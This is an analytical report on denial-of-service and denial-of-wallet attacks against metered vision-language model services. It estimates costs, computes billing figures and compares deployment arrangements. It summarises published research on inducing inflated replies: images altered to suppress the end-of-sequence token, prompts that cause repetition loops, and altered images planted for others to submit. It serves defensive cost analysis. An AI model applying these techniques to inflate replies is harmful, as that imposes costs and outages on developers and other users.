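# Denial of Service and Cost Exhaustion Against Hosted Multimodal AI Services

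## How a hosted vision-language service produces and limits a reply

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text as output. Few users run one on their own machines. Most send a picture and a question over the internet to a company whose hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Each word of the answer takes more GPU time, so an input that makes the model write far more than the task needs wastes money or time, and people can craft such inputs on purpose. Security researchers call this denial of service when it makes the service slow or unavailable, and denial of wallet when it leads to a large bill.

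A customer might upload a photograph of a broken lamp to the help assistant on a shop's website and ask whether the shop will replace it. The shop's software sends the photograph and question to an outside model provider, which runs the model and returns the reply.

### From photograph to tokens

The model works on tokens, the units of text or image data that it processes and the provider bills for. In text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, describe how a picture is usually converted into tokens. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector then converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The model receives the photograph, the question and the shop's standing instructions as one sequence of tokens.

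The number of tokens an image produces depends on its dimensions and the provider's rule, not its content. OpenAI covers the image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels and, for its recent models, multiplies the patch count by 1.2, so a 1024 by 1024 pixel photograph sent to gpt-6-astra produces 1,229 tokens. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude models use one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so a 1000 by 1000 pixel image produces 1,296. Some open models resize every image to a single internal size. InternVL3, one of the model families Zhan and colleagues measured, produces 265 image tokens whether the original is 224 or 896 pixels across.

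Altering a photograph's pixels without changing its dimensions does not change this count, so any extra cost must come from the reply.

### Prefill and decoding

The model handles the sequence in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes all the input tokens in one parallel pass and produces the first token of the reply. Some serving programs instead split a long prompt into chunks so that other requests can proceed in between (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026, *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*). Either way, the whole input is available from the start, so the GPU can keep its arithmetic units busy.

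Decoding produces the rest of the reply one token per step, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step, the GPU has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) from memory. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the GPU can generate tokens, and much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity sits idle unless the server processes other requests in the same step.

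Zhan and colleagues found that, across five small models on a laptop GPU, one output token took 11 to 39 times as long as one input token. *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues, 2026) timed the live commercial API of the French company Mistral and fitted a formula to the results. By that formula, a 10,000-token prompt takes about 0.2 seconds to process and a 1,000-token reply takes almost 7 seconds to generate.

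Long inputs can take a long time to process because part of the prefill computation grows with the square of the input's length. At 200,000 tokens, the same formula gives about 14 seconds for the prompt alone. *Towards Green AI* (2026), a study of models on software-development tasks, likewise found that prefill used the smaller share of energy except when the input was far longer than the output, as with prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and a reply limit of 10. A single photograph with a short question falls well outside that exception, provided the reply is longer than a few words.

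Energy use rises with the time a model takes to reply. Zhan and colleagues gave a small InternVL3 model the same 40 pictures with two different prompts. The model wrote 398 tokens on average and used 291 joules when asked to describe the image, but wrote 3 tokens and used 28 joules when asked to name the main object in one word. Prefill took 1.8 seconds in both cases, while decoding took 18 seconds for the description and 0.07 seconds for the one-word answer. Power draw was nearly the same (14.6 watts against 14.8), so nearly all the extra energy came from the device running for longer. The tests used small models on small devices serving one request at a time, so they do not establish whether decoding dominates in the same way on a server that handles many requests together.

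### What the KV cache stores

The model chooses each new token based on all the earlier ones, including the image tokens. Recomputing the intermediate results for every earlier token at each step would be very slow, so the server keeps these results in GPU memory, in what is called the key-value (KV) cache. The key and the value are lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. Roughly, the key determines how relevant that token is to the one the model is now producing, and the value is what the token contributes if it is relevant.

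Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of the cache for one request as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number.

The factor of 2 accounts for keys and values taking separate space, and the heads are parallel units within a layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes 128 KiB, so a reply of 100 tokens adds 12.5 MiB to the cache and one of 4,000 tokens adds 500 MiB. Anwar and Keshvadi calculated that on an NVIDIA L4, a GPU with 24 GB of memory, the weights take about 16 GB and the remaining space holds at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens each, if they share none of the cache. Generating 4,000 unnecessary tokens takes up about as much space as one of those requests until the reply ends.

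Each decoding step also rereads the whole cache and adds an entry to it. For a prompt of S tokens and a reply of T tokens, the server reads TS + T(T − 1)/2 cached positions, as Li and colleagues show. With 1,300 tokens of photograph and question, a reply of 1,000 tokens needs about 13 times as many of these reads as a reply of 100. Over moderate lengths, the time per reply climbs less steeply than this, because the weights are much bigger than the cache of any one request (16 GB against half a gigabyte in the L4 example). Krupp and colleagues tried a term for the square of the reply's length, found it statistically insignificant for replies of 500 to 2,000 tokens, and dropped it. Treating cost as proportional to length is reasonable at that scale, but probably underestimates the cost of replies in the tens of thousands of tokens.

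On a busy server, long replies also raise the energy used per token. They fill the cache in GPU memory, so fewer requests fit on the GPU together and each token accounts for a larger share of the energy needed to run it. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured text models on data-center GPUs and found that replies to reasoning problems were about ten times as long as those in ordinary conversation (6,988 tokens against 717 on average) but used 25 times the energy per reply. The factor of 25 applies to a server full of long replies, and a single inflated reply among hundreds of normal ones would raise the energy per token much less.

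### How a reply ends

Nothing in this process fixes the length of the reply in advance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one. One of these is the end-of-sequence token, which the user never sees. Generation stops when the server picks it, so the reply goes on if its probability stays low.

The last limit on a reply's length is the output cap, the maximum number of tokens a service allows in one reply. *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists the ways a Claude reply can finish. For a plain question, the main ones are ending naturally, reaching the cap the developer set for the request, and filling the context window, the total amount of text and image data the model can handle at once. A reply that reaches the cap still counts as a successful response, and only a field in the returned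 data distinguishes it from one that ended naturally. A developer whose software ignores that field could serve truncated, inflated replies for weeks without seeing an error.

The sample code on that page mostly sets a cap of 1,024 tokens, but Anthropic gives the maximum for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, as 128,000. A developer who leaves the cap at that maximum accepts a worst-case reply 125 times as long as a 1,024-token cap allows. The cap applies to each reply separately and does not limit the number of requests.

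### Verbose images, denial of service and denial of wallet

A verbose image is an image altered, often imperceptibly, so that a VLM writes a much longer reply than it would to the original. The term comes from Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*. With full access to a model's internals, they searched for tiny pixel changes that lower the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position in the reply. Replies from four open models grew roughly eightfold. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, also pushed the model to repeat itself, because a model that falls into a loop keeps producing tokens until an external limit stops it.

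"Inflated reply" is the wider term for any reply much longer than the task needs, whatever the cause. An altered image can inflate a reply, and so can a change of wording. The two prompts that Zhan and colleagues used produced replies that differed in length by a factor of more than 100, with no attack and no change to the pictures.

A denial-of-service attack overwhelms a system so that its legitimate users cannot use it. A denial-of-wallet attack instead harms its target by running up the bill for metered computing. The idea developed around serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a developer's small programs on demand and charges for the resources they use. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined the threat in that setting as "forced financial exhaustion". *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) treats it as closely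 related to denial of service, with the owner's computing budget as the resource under attack.

A denial-of-wallet attack can succeed while the service stays up, and it works best that way. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) includes undisturbed availability in its definition. A cloud system that adds machines as demand rises will absorb the attacker's requests, legitimate customers will notice nothing, and the owner may learn of the attack from the invoice. A model service that charges per token also bills by usage. Gao and colleagues compared verbose images to denial of service, but for a developer who pays per token, the financial loss seems the more immediate threat.

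### The parties and the kinds of deployment

Five parties may be involved in the question about the lamp. The model provider runs the model on GPUs that it owns or rents. The application developer, here the shop, writes the software around the model and sets the output cap for each request. The end user is the customer with the photograph. Other users, perhaps customers of different companies, may have requests on the same GPU at the same time, since servers commonly use continuous batching, which processes many requests together and admits a new one whenever any finishes. The attacker may be an end user, or somebody who plants an altered picture where an honest user or an automated program will submit it.

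The way a model is offered to the public determines who stands between an attacker and the hardware. On a consumer chat site such as claude.ai, people use the provider's own product, often on a subscription. With a metered API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), a developer's software sends requests to the provider, and the developer pays for each token, at a higher rate for output than for input. Anthropic sells the same model both ways, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, and also offers it through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can add another company between the attacker and the hardware.

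The shop's assistant is an application built on such an API. The shop holds the account with the model provider, so the person who sends the photograph does not see the billed usage.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented GPUs, as Anwar and Keshvadi did with Llama-3.1-8B on a single L4 in Google's cloud. A company that does this becomes its own model provider. It typically pays for the machine by the hour, whether or not the answers are useful, so the first effect of an inflated reply is lost capacity.

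One needlessly long answer about a lamp could therefore burden the provider, the shop, the customer or a stranger whose request shares the GPU. Who bears that burden under each arrangement? Is altering an image a practical way to impose it? An attacker seldom has access to the internals of a commercial model, an output cap limits each reply, and typing a request for a very long answer might work just as well.

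## What one inflated reply costs

Leaving discounts aside, a developer's charge for a single request on a metered API is

cost = input price × (image tokens + text tokens) + output price × output tokens.

The text tokens include the customer's question, the shop's standing instructions and any earlier conversation the software sends along. An inflated reply changes only the last term, so the bill grows by a smaller factor than the reply does.

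Suppose an input token costs one unit, an output token costs five, and a request has 1,500 input tokens, roughly a one-megapixel photograph and 200 words of text. With a 100-token reply, the request costs 1,500 + 5 × 100 = 2,000 units. With a 1,024-token reply, it costs 1,500 + 5 × 1,024 = 6,620 units. Making the reply 10.2 times as long therefore makes the request only 3.3 times as expensive.

This gap depends on how much of the ordinary bill pays for output. If that share is s and the reply grows by a factor g, the bill grows by a factor of 1 + s(g − 1). Here s is a quarter, so for very long replies the bill grows by about a quarter as much as the length. The share is close to 1 for a service that writes long answers to short questions, so its bill grows nearly as much as its replies, and close to 0 for a service that reads a large picture and answers in a word. However, those one-word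 replies also have the most room to grow.

### The bill at current prices

Output tokens usually cost five times as much as input tokens. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens on November 21, 2026, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10. On November 13, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at the same prices as Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the same prices as Sol, with Claude Opus 5.5 between them and Claude Haiku 5.5 far below. On October 11, Google charged $0.75 and $3.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and both prices double on January 1, 2027.

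At those prices, a request with 1,500 input tokens costs:

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 100-token reply | 1,024-token reply | 32,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 1.6 cents | 5.3 cents | $1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 0.8 cents | 2.6 cents | 65 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 0.4 cents | 1.3 cents | 32 cents |
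| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | 0.15 cents | 0.5 cents | 12 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.02 cents | 0.07 cents | 1.6 cents |

With a cap of 1,024 tokens, each inflated reply adds less than 4 cents even on the most expensive models in the table. An attacker would need about 27,000 such requests on those models, or more than two million on Haiku 5.5, to cost the developer an extra $1,000, so altering an image for this purpose hardly seems worth the effort.

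If the cap is 32,000 tokens, a reply that reaches it is 320 times the normal length and the request costs about 81 times as much as usual, so fewer than 800 requests on GPT-6.2 Astra add $1,000 to the bill. The highest cap a developer can set on either GPT-6.2 model is 128,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *Compare models* as of December 4, 2026. An Astra request with a reply of that length costs $5.13, and about 200 of them add $1,000.

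The price also depends on the service level. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for batch jobs, which run with a delay, and twice the standard rate in fast mode. Ultrafast, a still quicker option, costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March 1, when the $5.13 request would cost nearly $31.

Discounts on repeated input raise the growth factor without changing the loss. When a request begins with text that the provider has recently processed, it can reuse the stored results and charge less for that part. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for reused text. If all 1,500 input tokens qualified (unlikely, since the customer's photograph is usually new), the longer reply would multiply the bill by 9 instead of 3.3, but the extra charge would still be 3.7 cents.

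An inflated reply can also be billed again as input, because each request in a conversation resends the full history, as Anthropic explains in its guide to images. A 32,000-token reply from Claude Fable 5.2 therefore adds about 26 cents to every later turn, and after five turns the developer has paid for the reply twice. Where the caching discount applies, it cuts the added cost to less than a cent a turn.

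### Reasoning that the user never sees

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI bills these reasoning tokens as output but does not show them to API customers, according to its *Reasoning models*. Google also lists its output prices as "including thinking tokens". A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example in which a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer, so the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens.

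On GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same 1,500 input tokens, that request costs 14.4 cents, of which the visible answer accounts for only 1.2 cents. Lengthening the visible answer by 924 tokens, as in the earlier example, would raise this bill by about a quarter. An input that made the model reason for longer could cost far more, and the visible answer might still look normal. A developer would have to check the token counts returned with each reply, because the length of the text would not show the extra reasoning.

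The output cap limits reasoning and the final answer together, according to OpenAI guidance that a developer quotes in *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, an earlier thread on the forum. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, a model that needs 3,000 tokens of reasoning would stop before it wrote any answer. Developers who use reasoning models therefore have an ordinary reason to set the cap in the thousands or tens of thousands, where inflated replies start to get expensive.

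### The worst hour for one account

The output cap limits what one reply can cost. The most an account can lose in an hour depends on the rate limit, which is how much use a provider allows in a given period. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI allows 1 million tokens a minute in its Build tier, 4 million in Launch and 40 million in Grow.

If the limit counts input and output tokens alike, a request with 1,500 input tokens and a 128,000-token reply uses 129,500 tokens of the allowance and costs $5.13. An account in the Build tier could run 7.7 of these requests a minute and lose about $2,400 an hour. A Launch account could lose about $9,500 an hour, and a Grow account about $95,000. A weekend at the Build rate would cost roughly $114,000, unless a spending limit or an empty prepaid balance stopped the requests first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, accounts move to higher tiers automatically as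 they send more requests and spend more, so a long attack might raise the account's token limit.

These are upper limits, and reaching them takes some effort. Krupp and colleagues measured a speed of almost 7 seconds per 1,000 tokens on Mistral's API. At that speed, a reply of 128,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes, and an attacker would have to keep about 115 replies running at once to use up even the Build allowance.

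Lowering the output cap does surprisingly little to the hourly ceiling. For a Build account using its whole allowance on GPT-6.2 Astra, the arithmetic is:

| Length of each reply | Requests per hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37,500 | $600 |
| 1,024 tokens | 23,800 | $1,260 |
| 32,000 tokens | 1,790 | $2,310 |
| 128,000 tokens | 463 | $2,380 |

Cutting the reply cap from 128,000 to 1,024 tokens only halves the worst-case hourly cost. An attacker who can send unlimited requests doesn't need inflated replies to run up a bill, since normal ones cost $600 an hour. The rate limit counts tokens, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so reply length can change the hourly cost by at most a factor of five.

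Long replies do let the attacker send fewer requests. Going from 100 tokens to 128,000 quadruples the hourly loss and cuts the number of requests by a factor of 81. A few hundred requests an hour could pass for ordinary customers, whereas 37,500 would stand out at most small shops. The provider's request limit won't help much, because OpenAI allows a Build account 5,000 requests a minute for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, which is far more than the attack needs in any row of the table.

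A low cap therefore works best together with a limit on how many requests each user can send. If the shop allows each visitor ten questions an hour, one visitor can cost it at most $51 an hour with a cap of 128,000 tokens, and 53 cents an hour with a cap of 1,024.

### Large pictures, many pictures and video

Input can also raise the bill before the model writes anything. The most a single image can add depends on how the provider handles large images. Anthropic scales them down, so an image uses at most 4,784 tokens on Claude 4.7 and later models, which costs 3.8 cents at Fable 5.2's price. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI by default keeps images at their original size up to 30,000 patches and rejects anything larger. It multiplies the patch count by 1.2 to get the token count, so an image at the limit uses 36,000 tokens and costs 36 cents at $10 per million input tokens.

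An ordinary phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels uses 14,100 tokens under the same rule. Even without an attack, the developer pays 14 cents for it, the price of 2,820 output tokens. If this photograph replaces the one-megapixel picture in the first example, raising the reply from 100 to 1,024 tokens multiplies the bill by only 1.3. OpenAI also offers a "high" detail setting that shrinks the photograph to at most 2,500 patches, which lowers its cost to 3 cents.

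Including several images in one request raises its cost quickly. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images per request and Anthropic up to 600 on most models, but large images reach the limits on total input much sooner. GPT-6 Astra accepts 922,000 input tokens, enough for 25 images of the maximum size. Once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. At standard rates, the most expensive possible request uses the full input and output limits and costs about $28, two-thirds of it for input. A short prompt with the longest possible reply costs about $6.40 on the same model.

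The price increase is sharper for Claude Haiku 5.5, with Anthropic charging five times as much for both input and output once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Reading twenty images of the maximum size costs just under 1 cent, and adding a twenty-first raises the total to 5 cents.

By this arithmetic, an attacker can run up a larger bill with pictures than with words. But pictures are also much easier to control, because the shop's software knows their number and dimensions before sending them and can shrink or refuse them. An upload form that takes one photograph at a time rules out the $28 request. Nobody knows the length of a reply until the model finishes it, and the output cap is a crude substitute, because a cap low enough to stop every inflated reply will also cut off some legitimate ones.

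For live video, the charge depends on how long the connection stays open. Google charges $0.002 a minute for video input to Gemini 3.8 Live, its model for spoken conversation. An hour costs 12 cents, about as much as 26,700 tokens of text output from that model. A stream left open for a day costs $2.88. The loss from one stream is small, and the developer's software can close the stream after a fixed time.

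### How output length affects energy use

Providers choose their prices, which may not follow the cost of producing a reply. In *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, Zhan and colleagues measured one part of that cost, energy, for five VLMs of 1 to 4 billion parameters (weights). They ran the models on a laptop GPU and a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer made for robots and similar devices.

On the laptop, decoding took 86 to 97% of the energy for images of 448 by 448 pixels. The researchers calculated that removing all image tokens would save at most 10% of the energy for InternVL3-1B, the smallest model, while halving the output cap from 256 tokens to 128 would save about 45%. For two larger models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they estimated similar savings from the lower cap but only 3 or 4% from removing the image tokens.

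Energy use also varied widely among ordinary pictures. At the same resolution, InternVL3-1B used from 104 to 428 joules to describe a picture, because it wrote more about scenes with more objects. An operator looking for inflated replies would have to distinguish them from this normal variation.

Processing the image takes substantial energy in some models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B turns larger images into more tokens, and on the Jetson the share of its energy used for decoding fell from 94% at 224 by 224 pixels to 46% at 896 by 896. The reply did not get longer at the higher resolution, and the additional energy went to processing the image.

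The researchers also fitted a formula for the time each model takes on the laptop. For the request with 1,500 input tokens, the formula predicts that raising the reply from 100 to 1,024 tokens multiplies the time by 4.2 to 6.5, depending on the model. Power draw hardly changes, so energy should rise by about the same factor. This exceeds the 3.3-fold rise in the bill because an output token took 11 to 39 times as long as an input token on these devices, while providers charge only five times as much for it. The estimate extrapolates somewhat, since replies in the experiments were mostly a few hundred tokens long.

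The devices handled one request at a time, whereas a data-center server uses each reading of the weights for a whole batch of requests, which makes each output token much cheaper to produce. The measurements therefore don't show that providers undercharge for output. The five-to-one price ratio may partly reflect the savings from batching, although competition and demand also affect prices. Power draw may also not be constant on a shared server. The researchers attribute the constant draw to a single request keeping the small GPU fully busy, whereas the load on a shared server changes with the number of requests.

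Batching has limits, since Chung and colleagues found that a server full of long replies uses more energy per token. Longer replies surely raise energy use in a data center too, but the 11-to-39 ratio is for a laptop with one user and is a poor guide to a large provider's electricity bill.

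## Who pays for an inflated reply

A 32,000-token reply from GPT-6.2 Astra adds about $1.28 to somebody's costs, and the attacker may pay all, some or none of it. Cost asymmetry is the victim's loss divided by the attacker's spending. At a ratio of 1, the attacker spends a dollar for every dollar of harm, which makes sense only for someone with a grudge or much more money than the victim.

Suppose an attacker sends 300 requests in a month, each with 1,500 input tokens and a 32,000-token reply. The requests cost $388 at OpenAI's list price. Providers rarely publish their own computing costs, so we assume they are half the list price, or $194. We also assume that a subscription costs $20 a month. The victim's loss is net of anything the attacker pays the victim.

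| Arrangement | Attacker's spending | Victim's loss | Cost asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat | nothing | $194, to the provider | no finite value |
| Chat on a $20 subscription | $20 | $174, to the provider | 8.7 |
| Attacker's own metered account | $388 | none | 0 |
| Free application on a metered API | nothing | $388, to the developer | no finite value |
| Application on a $20 subscription | $20 | $368, to the developer | 18 |

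Even a free attack requires time, accounts and internet addresses. Altering an image also takes computing time, although the attacker can reuse one image for many requests. The ratios depend heavily on the output cap. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the 300 requests cost the developer $16, which a $20 subscription covers.

### Free and flat-rate chat

On a free chat site, the provider pays for every token. Fu and colleagues treat these sites as the main target for LingoLoop. They argue that per-token pricing normally deters this kind of attack because the attacker would have to pay for the computing time, but a free site has no such deterrent. They also expect the attack to cause shortages, since a few computers with different IP addresses could each send long-running requests until legitimate users saw a "server busy" message. As evidence that GPUs are scarce even at large providers, they cite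 slowdowns on the website of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They attribute these slowdowns to high demand, so the example is weak evidence of how many requests an attacker would need.

The attacker pays nothing. But a free site can limit use without charging for it, and the size of the loss depends on how it sets that limit.

A quota on messages still allows inflated replies. Suppose a free account allows 20 messages a day and the output cap is 8,000 tokens. With ordinary 100-token replies, the account uses 2,000 output tokens a day, worth 2 cents at the price of GPT-6.2 Sol. If every reply reaches the cap, it uses 160,000 tokens, worth $1.60. An attacker would need 625 such account-days to cost the provider $1,000, even if computing cost as much as the list price. A quota on tokens solves this problem, since an inflated reply only uses up the attacker's own allowance sooner. Google's free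 tier for the Gemini API has rate limits, and its dashboard tracks requests per minute, tokens per minute and requests per day (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*).

Logins make quotas harder to evade, because an attacker who wants another allowance has to open another account. Sites that don't require a login have to rely on a weaker identifier, such as the IP address, which an attacker with many machines can get around. Logins also let the provider close an attacker's account. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for all activity under the account, but a user on a free plan has no token bill.

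The output cap limits the damage from each message. LingoLoop reliably drove the tested models to their generation limits, and the largest increase Fu and colleagues report, 367 times the normal length, came after they relaxed those limits. Continuous batching also lets other requests share a GPU with a malicious query, whereas Fu and colleagues assume that each malicious query monopolizes one. On the L4 described earlier, a request of 4,096 tokens takes about a fifteenth of the available cache. A handful of such queries could plausibly fill a university's public demonstration running on one or two GPUs, but an attacker would need a great many at once to fill a large provider's servers.

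Flat-rate subscriptions work much the same way, except that the attacker pays a fee first. The provider's maximum loss is the cost of serving the full quota, minus that fee. Business plans can shift the loss to the subscriber. In Gemini Enterprise, a Google Cloud workplace product, a feature stops when the subscriber's users reach their shared quota, unless the subscriber has enabled extra use at pay-as-you-go rates. With extra use enabled, the subscriber pays for any inflated reply beyond the quota.

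### An attacker who pays per token

An attacker with a metered account pays for the waste. In the example, the attacker pays $388 for requests that cost the provider $194 to serve, so the provider makes money. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which lengthens replies with text prompts instead of images, lists both pay-per-use APIs and free services as facing a threat to their operating costs. For pay-per-use APIs, this seems wrong as long as the price covers the cost of the reply. Very long replies do reduce the margin. Chung and colleagues measured about two and a half times as much energy per token on a server full of them, but energy is only part of the price. The more serious harm is to other customers, who may have to wait.

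Pricing deters only attackers who pay their own bills. Someone using a stolen API key leaves the bill to its owner, and someone with a bad payment card may leave it to the provider. Providers therefore restrict new accounts. According to Google's *Billing*, new Gemini API customers by default buy at least $10 of credit in advance, and the API serves paid requests only while the balance is positive. Accounts billed after use start with a monthly cap of $250. Since March 2026, Google has also excluded Gemini API use from its $300 free trial for new cloud customers, which an attacker could otherwise use at Google's expense. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes an Evaluation tier with lower starting limits for some new organizations, partly to prevent fraud and abuse.

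### An end user of somebody else's application

If the attacker is a visitor to the lamp shop's website, the shop pays for the inflated reply, so per-token pricing does not deter the attacker. The provider still receives its normal price for every token and loses no money.

Fu and colleagues leave this arrangement out of their threat model, although it lets an attacker cause a larger loss with the same requests than on a free chat site. The chat site's operator would pay only for the computing, $194 in the example, while the shop also pays its provider's markup.

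The provider's controls are a poor substitute for the shop's own. The provider's rate limits apply to the shop's whole account, so the shop itself has to separate one abusive visitor from a hundred genuine ones. As calculated earlier, a limit of ten questions an hour and an output cap of 1,024 tokens limit one visitor's cost to 53 cents an hour. Requiring a login makes it harder for that visitor to return as somebody else, but many shops will not want one, because an assistant that answers questions before a sale is less useful if customers have to register first.

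Developers may also have little reason to choose a low output cap, which Anthropic calls max_tokens. Anthropic measures its limit on output tokens by what the model actually generates, and tells developers "there is no rate limit downside to setting a higher max_tokens value". A high cap also prevents truncated answers, but it raises the most a single visitor can cost the shop.

A paid application recovers some of the loss through its fee. An ordinary subscriber who asks GPT-6.2 Astra 300 questions a month costs the developer $4.80, leaving $15.20 of a $20 subscription. One attacker who gets 32,000-token replies costs the developer as much as it keeps from 24 ordinary subscribers. Free trials restore the asymmetry because a new account gets the same model before paying anything.

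### Open-weight models and reserved capacity

In Fu and colleagues' second scenario, companies build free or subscription services on open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama. The attacker downloads the model, uses full access to its internals to prepare an image, and sends that image to a service running the same model or a similar one. Fu and colleagues argue that per-token pricing does not deter this attack either.

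Per-token billing deters users from sending images that inflate the model's reply, because they pay for the extra tokens. Free and flat-rate services lack this deterrent, even if they run a closed model. Open weights make the image easier to prepare but don't affect who pays for the reply, so a company that hosts Qwen and bills its customers per token keeps the deterrent.

An operator that rents GPUs by the hour loses capacity instead of getting a larger bill. If one reply in 40 runs to 4,000 tokens and the others are 100 tokens long, that one accounts for just over half of all output tokens. A server already at its limit could serve only about half as many ordinary replies as before, if output is what limits it. When the GPU is mostly idle, such as at three in the morning, the same attack might cost the operator almost nothing, because the rent probably covers the extra electricity.

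Many operators add machines automatically when demand rises. This restores lost capacity but increases the bill, so the operator has to set a maximum number of machines. A spending limit may not help. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, caps don't pause ongoing charges for persistent resources such as compute and storage. An operator with GPUs running around the clock has to shut them down itself.

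Reserved capacity creates a similar loss for customers of closed models. The customer commits to paying for a set throughput, such as a number of tokens per minute, even if some of it goes unused. Google sells this as Provisioned Throughput, and Anthropic has a Priority Tier whose limits count input and output tokens separately. An inflated reply doesn't change the price of the reservation, but it uses tokens that the customer needed for something else.

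Suppose a business has reserved 100,000 output tokens a minute, enough for 1,000 ordinary replies of 100 tokens. At the speed Krupp and colleagues measured on Mistral's API, each reply produces about 8,600 tokens a minute, so twelve inflated replies running at once would use the entire reservation. Depending on the contract, further requests might wait, fail or move to ordinary per-token billing. If they move to per-token billing, the business pays for both the reservation and the overflow.

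Spending caps can make this worse. When a customer reaches a cap, Google Cloud also pauses use covered by the customer's spending commitments. An earlier version of its guidance named Provisioned Throughput among these commitments, but the current version does not. A business paused this way would keep paying for capacity it could no longer use.

### Images that other people submit

An attacker can also plant an altered image in a product listing, a shared document or a web page for others to submit unknowingly. Miao and colleagues include this route for text, giving contaminated documents and code repositories as examples. Whoever normally pays for the user's requests then pays for the inflated reply, which could be a chat provider or a developer with a metered account. An operator could also lose capacity, and a subscriber might lose part of a monthly quota.

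The attacker makes and posts the image once, but the loss grows each time a model processes it. Suppose a seller on an online marketplace posts an altered photograph, and 1,000 shoppers ask an assistant about the listing. On GPT-6.2 Astra, replies of 32,000 tokens instead of 100 would add $1,276 to the marketplace's bill. With replies capped at 1,024 tokens, the increase would be $37. If the marketplace has the model describe each photograph once and stores the description, the attack produces only one long reply, which costs at most $1.28.

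Logins and per-user quotas do little against this, because each shopper sends one reasonable question. The marketplace would have to notice that many long replies involve the same picture. If the shoppers use different assistants, nobody sees the whole pattern, and each developer sees only one unusually expensive reply. However, the attacker can't choose which model will process the image, what question will accompany it or whether anyone will submit it. The attack could cost its targets far more than it costs the attacker, or it could cost them nothing, and the attacker may never learn the result.

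Miao and colleagues also mention dishonest intermediaries. Some developers reach a model through another company's server, called a proxy. If that company charges per token with a markup, it could profit directly by altering requests to produce longer replies. However, a dishonest proxy could more simply overstate the token count without generating the extra tokens.

### Account liability

Providers' terms generally assign the cost to the account holder. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for the fees the account incurs. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement covers applications more explicitly, making the customer responsible for the activities of end users "who access the Services through a Customer Application", such as the lamp shop's visitors. The US government's version, approved in April 2026,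 keeps the rule that customers are responsible for activity under their accounts (OpenAI, 2026).

The contracts make no exception for replies that an attacker has lengthened. An inflated reply is a successful response, and the provider did the work of generating it. Google says it does not charge for tokens when a request fails with a 400 or 500 error, but a reply that reaches the output cap does not return such an error.

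The developer may have other duties. Anthropic requires customers to report promptly if their account is under a denial-of-service or similar attack that may harm the service. It may suspend access if it reasonably believes that its services are under attack or that serving the customer would materially increase its costs, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. OpenAI's customers may not permit end users to disrupt its services. A shop that failed to notice a strange photograph probably hasn't "permitted" disruption, but one that ignored repeated warnings would have a weaker case.

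### When a developer can get money back

Refunds are uncertain. OpenAI's fees are non-refundable except where the law or the agreement provides otherwise. Its customers have 30 days from the invoice date to dispute a charge, and must still pay the undisputed part. Prepaid credit usually can't be recovered. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* allow refunds only where the law requires them, and Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) make all credits non-refundable. Google refunds unused Gemini credit when an eligible customer switches to postpaid billing, but this doesn't cover credit that an attacker has already used.

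Google has a separate process for hijacked accounts. According to Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*, customers still owe for usage before a compromise or suspension and for the short period until the resources shut down, but they can ask for an adjustment, which Google considers case by case. A developer whose visitor uploaded a verbose image would have trouble using this process, because nobody broke into the account or stole a key, and the application worked as designed.

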